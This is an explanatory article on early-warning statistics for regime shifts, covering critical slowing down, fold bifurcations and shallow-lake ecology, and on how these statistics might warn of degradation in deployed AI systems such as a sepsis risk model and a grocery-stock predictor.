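# Early-warning indicators for regime shifts in deployed AI systems

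## What a regime is and what an early warning would have to show

An early-warning indicator is a statistic, computed from repeated measurements of a system, whose trend should show that a large and lasting change is near. Ecologists and climate scientists have developed such indicators for lakes, fish stocks, forests and ocean currents. The two they use most are variance and lag-1 autocorrelation, which is the correlation between each measurement and the one before it. Both should rise if a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances as it loses stability. Deployed AI systems also sometimes change abruptly. Whether these statistics could warn their operators depends on the kind of change.

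Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands is large and shallow, with an average depth of 1.5 metres. For most of the 1960s its water was clear to the bottom, which was covered in meadows of stoneworts, algae that grow like underwater plants. For years, waste water and streams from farmland carried nutrients into the lake. By the early 1970s the stoneworts had gone and blooms of cyanobacteria clouded the water all year round.

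In mid-March 2020, a machine-learning model at Instacart, an online grocery delivery service, began to go wrong. The model predicted whether a given shop had a given item in stock. According to Fortune (2020), changes in customer behavior during the pandemic caused an accuracy measure to fall from 93% to 61%, which alerted the company's engineers. The shock was sudden and came from outside, unlike the years of rising nutrients in the lake.

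### Regimes, thresholds and hysteresis

A regime is a characteristic pattern of behaviour that a system maintains and returns to after small disturbances. In a clear shallow lake, plants hold down the sediment, compete with algae for nutrients and shelter the water fleas that graze on algae, and the clear water in turn lets light reach the plants. A turbid lake stays turbid because bream stir up the bottom as they feed and cyanobacteria thrive in the shade they create. A regime shift is a large and lasting change from one regime to another, whatever its cause. Dredging and record rainfall clouded Lake Veluwe in 2002, long after it had recovered, but the water was clear again from 2003, so this was not a regime shift.

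The nutrient load is the lake's control parameter, a slowly changing condition that moves a system towards or away from a shift. Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2001), in *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems*, give a minimal model of how a gradual rise in it can end in a jump:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a - bx + r\,\frac{x^p}{x^p + h^p}$$

Here $x$ is the amount of nutrient suspended in algae, which makes the water turbid, and $a$ is the nutrient load from outside. The lake loses nutrient at rate $b$. The last term is recycling within the lake, which is small when $x$ is well below the threshold $h$ and rises towards its maximum $r$ when $x$ is above $h$. The rise is steeper when $p$ is larger.

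With $b = r = h = 1$, $p = 8$ and a load of $a = 0.5$, the lake has two stable states, a clear one at $x \approx 0.50$ and a turbid one at $x \approx 1.45$, separated by an unstable equilibrium at $x = 1$. As the load rises, the clear state moves up and the unstable equilibrium moves down. At $a \approx 0.66$ they merge at $x \approx 0.77$ and vanish, and the lake shifts to the turbid state, which is then at $x \approx 1.64$. A bifurcation is a value of the control parameter at which a stable state appears, disappears or loses its stability. A fold bifurcation is one at which a stable and an unstable state merge and vanish, as happens here. A lake may have no fold bifurcation. With $p = 2$ and the other parameters unchanged, recycling increases so gradually that the model has a single stable state at every load, and turbidity rises smoothly with nutrients.

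In the worked example, the lake clouds over when the load reaches 0.66 but does not clear until the load has fallen to about 0.39. Ecologists call this hysteresis, meaning that the forward and backward shifts happen at different values of the control parameter. *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes* (Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues, 2007) reports the same pattern in Lake Veluwe, where the stoneworts disappeared when total phosphorus rose above 0.20 milligrams per litre and returned only when it was below 0.10. In 1979 managers cut the phosphorus inflow from more than 3 grams per square metre a year to about 1. The algae declined promptly, but stirred-up sediment kept the water murky. The whole lake did not clear until 1996, after commercial fishing had removed much of the bream.

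As the load approaches the fold, a smaller disturbance can also tip the lake out of its clear state. At a load of 0.5, a disturbance must raise $x$ by about 0.50 to push the clear lake across the border; at a load of 0.6, a rise of 0.28 is enough. The average state shows little sign of this. Scheffer and colleagues remarked in 2001 that a system on a stable branch changes little before it switches, and that early-warning signals were therefore difficult to obtain. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003) added that the final trigger can be tiny, because past the threshold even a small change in conditions is enough. Researchers are therefore interested in how a system fluctuates around its average, where a loss of stability might show sooner.

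Researchers disagree about how many real lakes behave like the model. Ibelings and colleagues say that field data alone could not formally demonstrate cause and effect in Lake Veluwe. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, reject the two-state account for long records of chlorophyll-a, the pigment ecologists use to estimate the amount of algae in shallow lakes. The lake example still illustrates the terms well, though it is less secure as evidence of how real lakes behave.

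### When the data change and when the system changes

For a model in use, the counterpart of clear water is a familiar rate and pattern of errors. Distribution shift, a change after training in the model's inputs or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, can disrupt that pattern. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) describes it as change in the joint distribution of inputs, outcomes and their relationships, and its three usual forms follow from that definition. The Epic Sepsis Model, a program that scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can illustrate them.

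Suppose the hospital starts to admit older and sicker people, but a patient with given readings is as likely to have sepsis as before. Only the inputs have changed, which statisticians call covariate shift. It does harm if the model was always weak on patients like the new ones. Now suppose sepsis becomes twice as common, but septic and non-septic patients each have the same kinds of readings as before. This is label shift, a change in how often each label occurs, and risk scores that were right on average are now too low. Finally, suppose a new virus arrives, and the fever and fast breathing that used to point to bacterial sepsis now often point to something else. This is concept shift, a change in the relation between input and label, and it makes answers that used to be right wrong. A real event can cause all three shifts at once, as the pandemic may well have done.

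Answers can also get worse when users' requests stay the same. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs degraded the replies of Anthropic's language model, Claude. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that one bug began sending 0.8% of requests for one version of Claude to the wrong type of server on 5 August. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made it worse, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. In March and April 2026, Anthropic released three changes that lowered the quality of its programming tool, Claude Code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stayed the same. One change was a standing instruction to be less wordy. The model receives such an instruction as part of its input, but for a user who repeated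 yesterday's request, the system had changed. "Unchanged inputs" therefore has to refer to what reaches the whole deployed system from outside.

An operator can often tell whether the system or the data has changed by running a fixed set of test questions at intervals. If the answers get worse, the system has changed. If they hold steady while errors in the field rise, the data probably have. But the check only detects faults that affect the answers to those questions. Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the faults of 2025, and the company admits in its account of the 2026 episode that neither internal use nor evaluations reproduced those problems at first.

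These changes need not be regime shifts like the lake's. A frozen model's weights do not change between releases, so its error rate may be steady only because its inputs are steady, with nothing to pull it back after a disturbance. The change can also be gradual, as it was in the four unaltered clinical AI systems that Kopanitsa followed for 18 to 24 months. Conversely, a model can fail abruptly without an abrupt change in the data. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, simulated deployments of small models on 32 datasets chosen for having no sudden breaks. On one dataset, a neural network stayed accurate for about a year after training and then deteriorated sharply, while a simple linear model held up. The neural network's decline looks like the lake's, but a similar curve is not evidence of a similar mechanism.

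### Noticing a shift and warning of one

People use "early warning" for three tasks: establishing that a shift has happened, noticing one that is under way, and warning of one before it starts. The sepsis model's record in the pandemic helps distinguish them. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts week by week around the hospitals' first Covid-19 case. In each of the eight weeks before that case, 9% or 10% of patients set off an alert on a given day. The share was 9% in the week of the first case, then rose to 11%, 15%, 21% and 23% over the next four weeks.

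An alarm at 21 or 23 would have confirmed a shift that nurses had already noticed. The University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts between three and four weeks after its first Covid-19 admission because staff complained that there were too many. An alarm at 11 or 15 would have been useful because it would have caught the shift in progress. A warning in the strict sense would have needed some sign in the flat weeks, but the averages show none, and the news was a better guide. It is also unclear how inaccurate the model was. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call the Michigan alerts spurious, but Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. They point out that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which left sicker patients on the wards.

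Late labels make it even harder to tell an early warning from the detection of a shift that has already happened. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the example of a lender who learns of a default months after granting the loan. In Kopanitsa's clinical systems, confirmation of sepsis took 3 to 14 days and confirmation of an outpatient diagnosis took 2 to 8 weeks. An alarm can therefore come before the first confirmed errors but after the shift. Change detectors, which report that data or errors have already changed, can be useful in that gap. For instance, the method in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) aims to detect a harmful shift quickly once it has occurred. Showing that a method does this takes different evidence from showing that it can predict a shift.

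### How to score a warning

Imagine an analyst with records of ten deployed models, five of which later shifted. For each one she scores the trend in some indicator, from −1 for a steady fall to 1 for a steady rise, using only data from before any shift. The made-up results are:

| Later history | Trend scores |
|---|---|
| Shifted | 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 |
| Did not shift | 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.0 |

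If she raises an alarm at any score above 0.55, she catches three of the five models that shifted, a sensitivity of 60%. She also raises an alarm for one of the five that did not shift, a false-alarm rate of 20%. With a threshold of 0.35, she would catch four of the five that shifted and wrongly flag two of the five that did not. A lower threshold misses fewer shifts but raises more false alarms, so either figure alone is of little use to a reader.

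The AUC (area under the curve) summarizes the indicator's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the indicator ranks a random case that shifted above a random case that did not. The ten models make 25 such pairs, and the shifted model has the higher score in 18 of them, so the AUC is 18/25, or 0.72. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means the indicator tends to give higher scores to cases that did not shift.

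An indicator with a respectable AUC can still be useless as an alarm if shifts are rare. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 models, of which 10 will shift this month, and uses the 0.55 threshold. She gets 6 correct alarms and 198 false ones from the 990 models that will not shift, so only about 3% of her alarms are correct. She also has to decide beforehand what counts as a shift. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) points out that methods that look for any distribution shift are prone to false positives when the shift doesn't harm the model's performance.

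AUC doesn't measure how early a warning comes, so lead time, the time between a warning and the shift it warns of, matters as well. If a model shifts on day 100 and the alarm sounds on day 86, the lead time is 14 days. But if the indicator depends on labels that arrive ten days late, its value for day 86 can't be computed until day 96, which leaves four days to act. Very long lead times are suspect because an alarm that stays on for years will eventually precede a shift. The analyst therefore has to fix in advance how soon a shift must follow for the warning to count.

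### Three questions for every case

*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) separates three requirements that discussions of early warning tend to merge. The paper concerns ecological monitoring, but the requirements apply to AI systems with little change.

An early warning is plausible only if the system can undergo the kind of shift that gives a signal. The theory behind rising variance and autocorrelation applies to systems in which a control parameter moves slowly towards a bifurcation and disturbances stay mild. It does not predict a signal before a sudden shock, such as the pandemic's effect on Instacart. An analyst who computes the statistics without checking which kind of shift is possible has assumed that the theory applies.

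**Detectability** is whether the signal can be measured in the data available. The record must be long enough, the measurements must be frequent enough, and the measured quantity must follow the state that matters. Lake Veluwe is a famous example of a regime shift but a poor one for detectability. Phosphorus measurements began in 1969 and chlorophyll measurements in 1971, when the shift was almost over, and Ibelings and colleagues had to reconstruct the stoneworts of the 1960s from counts of the birds that fed on them. The measurements began too late to show whether the lake's fluctuations changed in the years before the shift. Operators of AI systems may have far more data, but a quantity with plenty of data, such as the number of alerts, can be a poor proxy for the error rate.

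**Predictive utility** is whether the signal separates systems that will shift from those that will not, early enough to act. An indicator can rise as theory predicts and still fail this test if it also rises in healthy systems. Proverbio and colleagues found this in ten beehives, where variance and autocorrelation distinguished collapsing colonies from survivors about as well as guessing, or worse. They also require a signal to add information beyond what ordinary changes in the system's state already provide. For a deployed model, the obvious baseline is its plain error rate, or the best available estimate of it.

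A yes to one question does not settle the next. A statistic might predict failures in one company's models even if the theory does not hold there, for reasons unrelated to bifurcations. It would be a useful alarm for those models, but there would be no theoretical reason to expect it to work elsewhere. Showing predictive utility also always requires cases in which no shift occurred. Even a complete history of Lake Veluwe would not be enough, because one would also need comparable lakes that took in the same nutrients and stayed clear.

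## Why some systems recover more slowly before they change

When a storm stirs up sediment in the model lake, $x$ rises a little above its stable value and then drifts back, more slowly at higher nutrient loads. The excess decays at a rate of 0.93 per unit of time when the load is 0.5, 0.73 when it is 0.6, and 0.35 when it is 0.65. The rate reaches zero at the fold, near a load of 0.66. Ecologists call this critical slowing down, meaning that recovery from small disturbances slows as a stable state nears the loss of its stability. Variance and lag-1 autocorrelation are useful because they can reveal this slowing in a record of ordinary fluctuations, without anyone having to disturb the lake.

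### From recovery rate to autocorrelation and variance

Let $f(x)$ be the rate at which a system's state $x$ changes in the absence of noise. At a stable state $x^*$ this rate is zero. For a small deviation $\eta = x - x^*$, one can replace the curve $f$ by its tangent at $x^*$, a step called linearisation. Adding noise gives

$$\frac{d\eta}{dt} = \lambda\eta + \sigma\,\xi(t), \qquad \lambda = f'(x^*)$$

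The recovery rate $\lambda$ is the slope of $f$ at the stable state. It is negative, so a deviation in either direction shrinks. The strength of the noise is $\sigma$, and $\xi(t)$ is white noise, meaning random disturbances that are independent from one moment to the next. Le Penru, Bury and colleagues (2025), in *Prospects for Acoustically Monitoring Ecosystem Tipping Points*, derive both indicators from this equation.

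Without noise, a deviation shrinks as $e^{\lambda t}$, so the time it takes to fall to about 37% of its original size is $1/|\lambda|$. Now suppose an analyst measures the system at intervals of $\Delta t$. Between one measurement and the next, the old deviation shrinks by the factor $e^{\lambda\Delta t}$ and some new noise $\varepsilon_n$ arrives:

$$\eta_{n+1} = e^{\lambda\Delta t}\,\eta_n + \varepsilon_n$$

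Multiply both sides by $\eta_n$ and take the average. The new noise has nothing to do with the old deviation, so that term averages to zero, and what remains on the right is $e^{\lambda\Delta t}$ times the variance. Dividing by the variance gives the lag-1 autocorrelation:

$$\rho_1 = e^{\lambda\Delta t}$$

For the variance $V$, it is easiest to think of a balance. Noise adds variance at a rate of $\sigma^2$ per unit of time. The pull towards the stable state removes it at a rate of $2|\lambda|V$, since the square of a deviation shrinks twice as fast as the deviation. The two rates are equal when

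$$V = \frac{\sigma^2}{2|\lambda|}$$

For data in discrete steps, textbooks often use the equivalent formula $s^2/(1-\rho_1^2)$ for the variance, where $s^2$ is the variance of the noise added in each step.

As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the autocorrelation approaches 1 and the variance grows without limit, because disturbances fade more slowly. Consecutive measurements share more of the effects of past disturbances, so they are more alike. The effects of more disturbances also add up in each measurement, so the measurements spread out more.

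### A fold bifurcation in numbers

The simplest equation with a fold bifurcation is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \mu - x^2 + \sigma\,\xi(t)$$

When the control parameter $\mu$ is positive, there is a stable state at $\sqrt{\mu}$ and an unstable one at $-\sqrt{\mu}$. They merge when $\mu$ reaches zero. The slope of $\mu - x^2$ is $-2x$, so the recovery rate at the stable state is $\lambda = -2\sqrt{\mu}$. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and a measurement every 0.5 units of time, the two formulas give:

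| $\mu$ | Stable state | $\lambda$ | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | −2.0 | 0.37 | 0.0025 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.61 | 0.0050 |
| 0.09 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.74 | 0.0083 |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.82 | 0.0125 |

The variance rises fivefold, but much of the rise comes late. The first three-quarters of the fall in $\mu$ only doubles it.

By $\mu = 0.04$ the linear approximation is becoming inaccurate. One standard deviation below the stable state, the term that linearisation ignores cancels more than a quarter of the pull back towards that state. The unstable state is also much closer, fewer than four standard deviations away compared with 40 when $\mu = 1$, so an unlucky run of disturbances could push the system past it before the fold. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) say in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* that this will often happen.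 A rising indicator can therefore signal a growing risk, but it is hard to use it to predict when the system will change.

The example also helps explain why analysts compute both variance and autocorrelation. If $\sigma$ doubles while $\mu$ stays at 1, the variance rises from 0.0025 to 0.01, almost as much as it does on the way to the fold. The autocorrelation stays at 0.37, because $\sigma$ does not appear in its formula. Measurement error, however, lowers the measured autocorrelation. If each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the measured autocorrelation rises from 0.18 to 0.68 instead of from 0.37 to 0.82. Therefore, no fixed value of autocorrelation marks danger, and Scheffer and colleagues recommend interpreting the indicators in relative terms.

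The centre manifold theorem justifies applying an equation this simple to a lake. As Le Penru and colleagues explain, a complex system near a local bifurcation behaves like one of a few simple prototypes, and the equation above is the prototype for the fold. This is why researchers hope to use the same statistics on systems that have little else in common. However, the theorem applies only near a bifurcation, and a time series alone does not establish that one is near.

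### From return times to fluctuations

Kefi et al. (2013) trace the search for indicators back to Gilmore, who wrote of "catastrophe flags" in 1981. Wissel (1981), in *Lassen sich ökologische Instabilitäten Vorhersagen?* ("Can ecological instabilities be predicted?"), showed that an ecological system takes longer to return to equilibrium as it approaches a threshold. He suggested locating the threshold by extrapolation. In the fold example, the return time is $T = 1/(2\sqrt{\mu})$, so $1/T^2 = 4\mu$. Return times measured at $\mu = 1$ and $\mu = 0.25$ would give values of 4 and 1 for $1/T^2$, and a straight line through these values, plotted against $\mu$, reaches zero at the fold. By 1984 Wissel had a general law for the increase in return time, and preliminary harvesting experiments on rotifers (microscopic water animals) agreed well with it.

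This approach requires someone to disturb the system and watch it recover, which is rarely practical for a large lake. Carpenter and Brock (2006), in *Rising variance*, looked instead at a lake's natural fluctuations. They simulated a lake becoming murky, with random variation in nutrient inflow and in recycling within the lake. The standard deviation of phosphorus in the water rose about a decade before the shift. They measured the standard deviation around the predictions of a simple time-series model, so the method didn't require detailed knowledge of the lake. Climate researchers had meanwhile found rising autocorrelation in a model of ocean circulation.

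In a 2009 review, Scheffer and colleagues combined these lines of research and extended them to asthma attacks, epileptic seizures and financial markets. They described the theory for simple models as quite strong but were more cautious about real data, where they expected both missed shifts and false alarms.

### From a raw record to a trend

Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, set out a now-standard procedure. They tried it on a simulated population as grazing pressure rose steadily over 1,000 time steps. The population collapsed at about step 970, and they analysed the data up to that point.

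The analyst first removes the trend. In the fold example, the stable state slides from 1 to 0.2 while the fluctuations around it have a standard deviation of about 0.1 or less, so most of the variance in the raw record would come from the slide. Dakos and colleagues subtracted a smoothed version of the series, in which each value is a weighted average of its neighbours. The bandwidth, which determines how far the averaging reaches, was 10% of the record. They then computed the autocorrelation and standard deviation inside a window of 485 points, half the record, and repeated this as they moved the window one point at a time to the end.

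Kendall's τ measures how consistently the indicator values rise over time. It is the number of pairs of values in which the later value is higher, minus the number in which it is lower, divided by the total number of pairs. If an indicator runs 0.40, 0.45, 0.43, 0.52, 0.60, nine of the ten pairs rise and one falls, so τ is 0.8. In the simulated population, τ for autocorrelation was 0.94.

Even a high τ can arise by chance, so the last step is to compare it with values from surrogate data, which are artificial series that resemble the detrended record but have no built-in approach to a bifurcation. Dakos and colleagues fitted a linear model to the record, used it to generate 1,000 surrogates, and ran the same calculation on each. Chance alone would produce the trend in autocorrelation no more than once in 1,000 times. For the standard deviation the figure was 7.3%, above the usual 5% threshold,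 even though the record came from a simulation with nearly 1,000 evenly spaced points and a known fold ahead.

A probability of this kind as small as 0.1% means that a linear system with constant properties would rarely produce such a trend. It does not mean a 99.9% chance of a shift, as Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu (2020) stress in *Practical Guide of Using Kendall's τ*. Something else may have changed, such as the disturbances themselves.

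In *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change*, Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues (2008) found rising autocorrelation before all eight ancient climate shifts they examined. To test whether the trends could be chance, they compared them with three kinds of surrogate: reshuffled data, series with the same mix of frequencies, and series with the same lag-1 autocorrelation. Individually, about half of the trends could well have been chance, but all eight together were very unlikely to be. The three strongest trends came from the records with the most data, each with more than 450 points.

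### How the settings alter the result

A short window gives noisy estimates because it contains few points. With a long window, neighbouring windows share most of their data, so the indicator changes slowly and tends to drift in one direction for long stretches. This produces large values of τ even when nothing is happening. Chen and colleagues measured the effect in 400 simulated populations under constant conditions. A value of τ that was higher than 90% of the results with a window of 5% of the record was higher than only 60% of them with a window of 50%.

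Both studies by Dakos and colleagues used windows half as long as the record. Their significance tests account for this because they used the same window length for the surrogates, but their raw τ values can't be compared with values from shorter windows. Chen and colleagues recommend short windows where there is enough data. They also propose a modified Mann-Kendall test, which is quicker than using surrogates. It estimates from a single record how much the overlap between windows widens the range of τ that chance would produce.

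Choosing a bandwidth involves a similar compromise. Too wide a bandwidth leaves part of the trend in the data, which makes neighbouring points more alike and so raises the autocorrelation. Too narrow a bandwidth removes the slow fluctuations that the analyst is looking for. Dakos and colleagues found that some narrow bandwidths made the standard deviation of their simulated population fall instead of rise, although the autocorrelation rose at every setting they tried. *Probabilistic multivariate early warning signals* (2022) warns that such settings can create both false alarms and misses, but two of the methods it tests were not very sensitive to them.

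Infrequent sampling also makes slower recovery harder to detect. With a measurement every 5 units of time instead of every 0.5, the autocorrelation in the fold example rises only from almost zero to 0.14, because most of each disturbance has faded before the next reading. The variance is unaffected, but fewer readings make it harder to estimate. When Chen and colleagues simulated populations approaching a shift, τ was mostly positive with 2,000 or more observations. With 200 or fewer over the same period, positive and negative values were about equally common, as in random data.

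With so many settings to choose from, an analyst can search for the ones that give the strongest trend. Dakos and colleagues acknowledged in 2008 that they could have obtained more significant results by tailoring the settings to each record. *Detecting Early-warning signals in Time Series of Visits to Points of Interests* (2020), a study of people's movements during the Covid-19 pandemic, used the combination of window and bandwidth that maximised τ to date the change in behaviour. Choosing settings this way inflates τ, so a fair test would have to repeat the same search on the surrogates.

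An alarm that runs as data arrive has a related problem, since it can go off by accident at every step. *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks* (2026) addresses this by running each surrogate through the whole monitoring period and recording its highest test statistic. It sets the alarm threshold from these maxima, which limits the chance of any false alarm over the period if the surrogates model a healthy system well.

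Even with careful settings, the indicator may not separate systems that will shift from those that will not. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) fitted two models to each record, one of a stable system and one of a deteriorating one, and simulated 500 series from each model. The values of τ from the two models overlapped extensively, so τ alone would often fail to distinguish a deteriorating system from a stable one.

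### Other indicators

The most direct indicator, proposed by Wissel, is how quickly the system recovers from a small push. The share of the deviation left after one unit of time is $e^{\lambda}$. In the fold example, that is 14% when $\mu = 1$ and 67% when $\mu = 0.04$. Scheffer and colleagues point out that the push can be very small, so the test need not risk setting off the shift. They add that in a large system, disturbing one small part may be enough.

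Critical slowing down also strengthens slow fluctuations more than fast ones. For the linear equation above, the strength of fluctuations at angular frequency $\omega$ is proportional to $\sigma^2/(\lambda^2 + \omega^2)$. When $\lambda$ goes from −2 to −0.4, the slowest fluctuations become 25 times as strong, while those at $\omega = 10$ grow by only 4%. Analysts look for this shift by comparing the strength of fluctuations at the low and high ends of the frequency spectrum. The shift provides much the same information as rising autocorrelation, so it isn't independent evidence.

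Skewness, the lopsidedness of the fluctuations, changes for a different reason. Near a fold, the pull back is weaker on the side where the unstable state lies, so the system lingers there and its measurements have a longer tail on that side. Skewness rises or falls depending on whether the alternative state is above or below the present one. The signal can be weak. In the population that Dakos and colleagues simulated, skewness changed in the expected direction, but chance could easily have produced the trend.

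If the noise is strong enough, the system may flicker, jumping back and forth between two stable states before it settles in the new one. The variance then rises because the measurements come from two separate clusters, and it can fall again before the shift is complete. In a second simulation by Dakos and colleagues, with stronger noise and 10,000 time steps, the standard deviation rose until about step 8,000 and then declined because the system was spending most of its time in the new state. Dakos and colleagues do not consider methods for detecting flickering to be early warnings in the strict sense, since the system has already changed state several times.

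In a system of many connected parts, such as patches of vegetation, neighbouring parts tend to become more alike as a shift approaches. This spatial correlation is a practical indicator because one snapshot of many patches contains far more information than one point in a time series. But it does not appear in every system. Scheffer and colleagues report that in models of dry grazing land, the warning is instead a change in the vegetation's pattern from mazes to spots.

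### Assumptions behind the formulas

The formulas for variance and autocorrelation hold only under certain conditions:

- The system has a stable state and fluctuates around it. Something must pull it back after a disturbance, or there is no recovery rate to estimate.
- The control parameter moves slowly compared with the system's recovery. Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, note that the standard account treats the change as infinitely slow. The variance approaches the value in the formula at a rate of $2\lvert\lambda\rvert$, so it lags further behind as the fold gets closer. If conditions change faster than the system can follow, it may shift without passing a bifurcation at all.
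- The noise is small, uncorrelated in time and constant in strength. Large disturbances make the linear approximation invalid, as Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*, explain. With noise that includes occasional enormous jumps, the linearised system has no finite variance, according to *Early warning signs of critical transitions* (2023). Noise that is itself correlated in time can also mislead an analyst, a problem that *Warning signs for non-Markovian bifurcations* (2021) examines.
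- The measured variable reflects the direction in which the system is losing stability. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) gives the example of an object that moves with friction between two resting places. As one resting place is about to vanish, the autocorrelation of the object's position approaches 1, but that of its velocity settles at a lower value that depends only on the friction and the sampling interval. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, describe a similar case in a model of a population with juveniles, adults and predators. The signals appeared only in the number of juveniles, and only when the random disturbances affected the juveniles alone.

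## Transitions without warnings and warnings without transitions

If one of the assumptions behind the formulas fails, a system can shift without any rise in variance or autocorrelation. The indicators can also rise in a system that is not about to shift. Both errors occur even in very simple models with known equations, where poor data cannot explain them.

### Chance shifts before the bifurcation

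A noise-induced shift happens when a chance fluctuation carries a system out of a state that is still stable. In the fold example, $dx/dt = \mu - x^2$ plus noise, the system has to get from the stable state at $\sqrt{\mu}$ past the unstable one at $-\sqrt{\mu}$. All the way, it moves against a pull of strength $\mu - x^2$. Adding up that pull over the whole distance gives the height of the barrier:

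$$\Delta U = \int_{-\sqrt{\mu}}^{\sqrt{\mu}} (\mu - x^2)\,dx = \tfrac{4}{3}\,\mu^{3/2}$$

When the noise is weak compared with the barrier, a formula by the physicist Hendrik Kramers gives the average time until the system escapes:

$$T \approx \frac{2\pi}{|\lambda|}\; e^{\,2\Delta U/\sigma^2}$$

Here $\lambda = -2\sqrt{\mu}$ is the recovery rate and $\sigma$ the strength of the noise. With $\mu = 0.04$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the barrier is 0.0107 and the average escape time is about 130 units. This barrier is rather low for the formula, and the exact average is nearer 160. The escape times for the four values of $\mu$ used earlier are:

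| $\mu$ | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance | Average escape time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.0025 | about 10¹¹⁶ |
| 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.0050 | about 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| 0.09 | 0.74 | 0.0083 | about 14,000 |
| 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.0125 | about 130 |

Between the last two rows, the variance rises by half and the autocorrelation by 0.08, but the expected wait becomes about 100 times shorter. Chekroun and Lucarini explain this mismatch in *Ruelle-Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026). The recovery rate shrinks with the square root of the distance to the fold, whereas the barrier shrinks with the distance to the power 3/2, and the expected wait depends exponentially on the barrier. The indicators therefore rise much more slowly than the risk.

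The indicators also take time to compute. With a reading every 0.5 units, a window of 200 readings spans 100 units. At $\mu = 0.04$, the system has about an even chance of shifting while the analyst collects one window of readings. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* calls this a "race against the clock". If $\mu$ needs several hundred more units to fall to zero, the system will almost certainly shift before it reaches the bifurcation. If $\mu$ stays at 0.04, the system will still shift eventually, with no trend in the indicators.

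The indicators can even fall as a chance shift becomes more likely. Titus, Gelbaum and Watson (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, consider a barrier that keeps its height while the distance across it shrinks. If the distance halves, the system recovers four times as fast, which cuts the variance to a quarter, but the average escape time also falls to a quarter. They simulated 5,000 populations that were losing territory and would die out below a critical size. Variance and autocorrelation dropped by more than half, and no population survived beyond 871 units of time. An analyst looking for slower recovery would have thought these populations were becoming safer. Falling variance is not a reliable warning either, since Titus and colleagues concede that it can also accompany a rising barrier.

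### Discontinuous jumps that do give a warning

In physics, a first-order transition is a discontinuous jump from one state to another, such as the freezing of water. Some sources say that these transitions give no warning, which is true when noise carries the system over a barrier, but slowing does precede a jump produced by a fold bifurcation.

One equation can show both cases. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, use a system with two stable states:

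$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 3x - x^3 + c$$

Both states exist while the control parameter $c$ is between −2 and 2. They are equally stable at $c = 0$, and the upper state is more stable when $c$ is above zero. If the noise is strong enough, or $c$ rises slowly enough, the system crosses the barrier in both directions and spends most of its time in the more stable state. Its usual state therefore changes from the lower to the upper one as $c$ passes zero. At that point the recovery rate in the lower state is −6, which is far from zero, so there is no slowing to detect.

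If the noise is weak, the system stays in the lower state long after the upper one has become more stable, much as very pure water can stay liquid below its freezing point. The recovery rate is −4.0 at $c = 1$, −1.2 at $c = 1.9$ and zero at $c = 2$, where the lower state vanishes in a fold and $x$ jumps from −1 to 2.

Calling an AI system's collapse "first-order" describes the jump but does not establish whether slowing comes before it. That depends on whether noise pushes the system into the new state before it reaches the limit of stability.

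### Fast changes and shocks

A rate-induced shift happens because conditions change too fast for the system to follow. Suppose $\mu$ stays at 0.25 in the fold example, but the stable and unstable states both slide upwards, always 1 unit apart. Without noise, the system can move upwards at a speed of at most 0.25, which it reaches midway between the two states. If the states slide faster than this, the system falls behind, the unstable state overtakes it and it escapes downwards. A stable state still exists at every moment, and if the sliding stopped, the recovery rate there would still be −1. Slowing would appear if the sliding sped up gradually, because the system would lag further behind, into the region where the pull is weaker, but it would not appear if the sliding sped up suddenly.

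A large enough shock can cause a shift without any loss of stability. At $\mu = 0.25$, one downward push of more than 1 unit takes the system past the unstable state, and its earlier fluctuations can't be used to predict when the push will come. Boettiger and colleagues cite lakes where floods caused shifts between high and low levels of an invasive plant. They add that slow decline and a shock can combine. Some researchers think climate change had put ecosystems under near-critical stress just before the Chicxulub meteor impact. If so, indicators might have shown that the ecosystems were vulnerable, but they could not have predicted the impact.

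A regime shift in one system can be the sudden change that tips another. Ashwin and colleagues study pairs in which a slow system drives a faster one. Conditions for the fast system barely change while the slow system drifts towards its own bifurcation, but they change quickly when the slow system shifts, and the fast system may shift too. An analyst who watches only the fast system will typically get no warning until the slow system is already shifting, however long the slow system's decline took.

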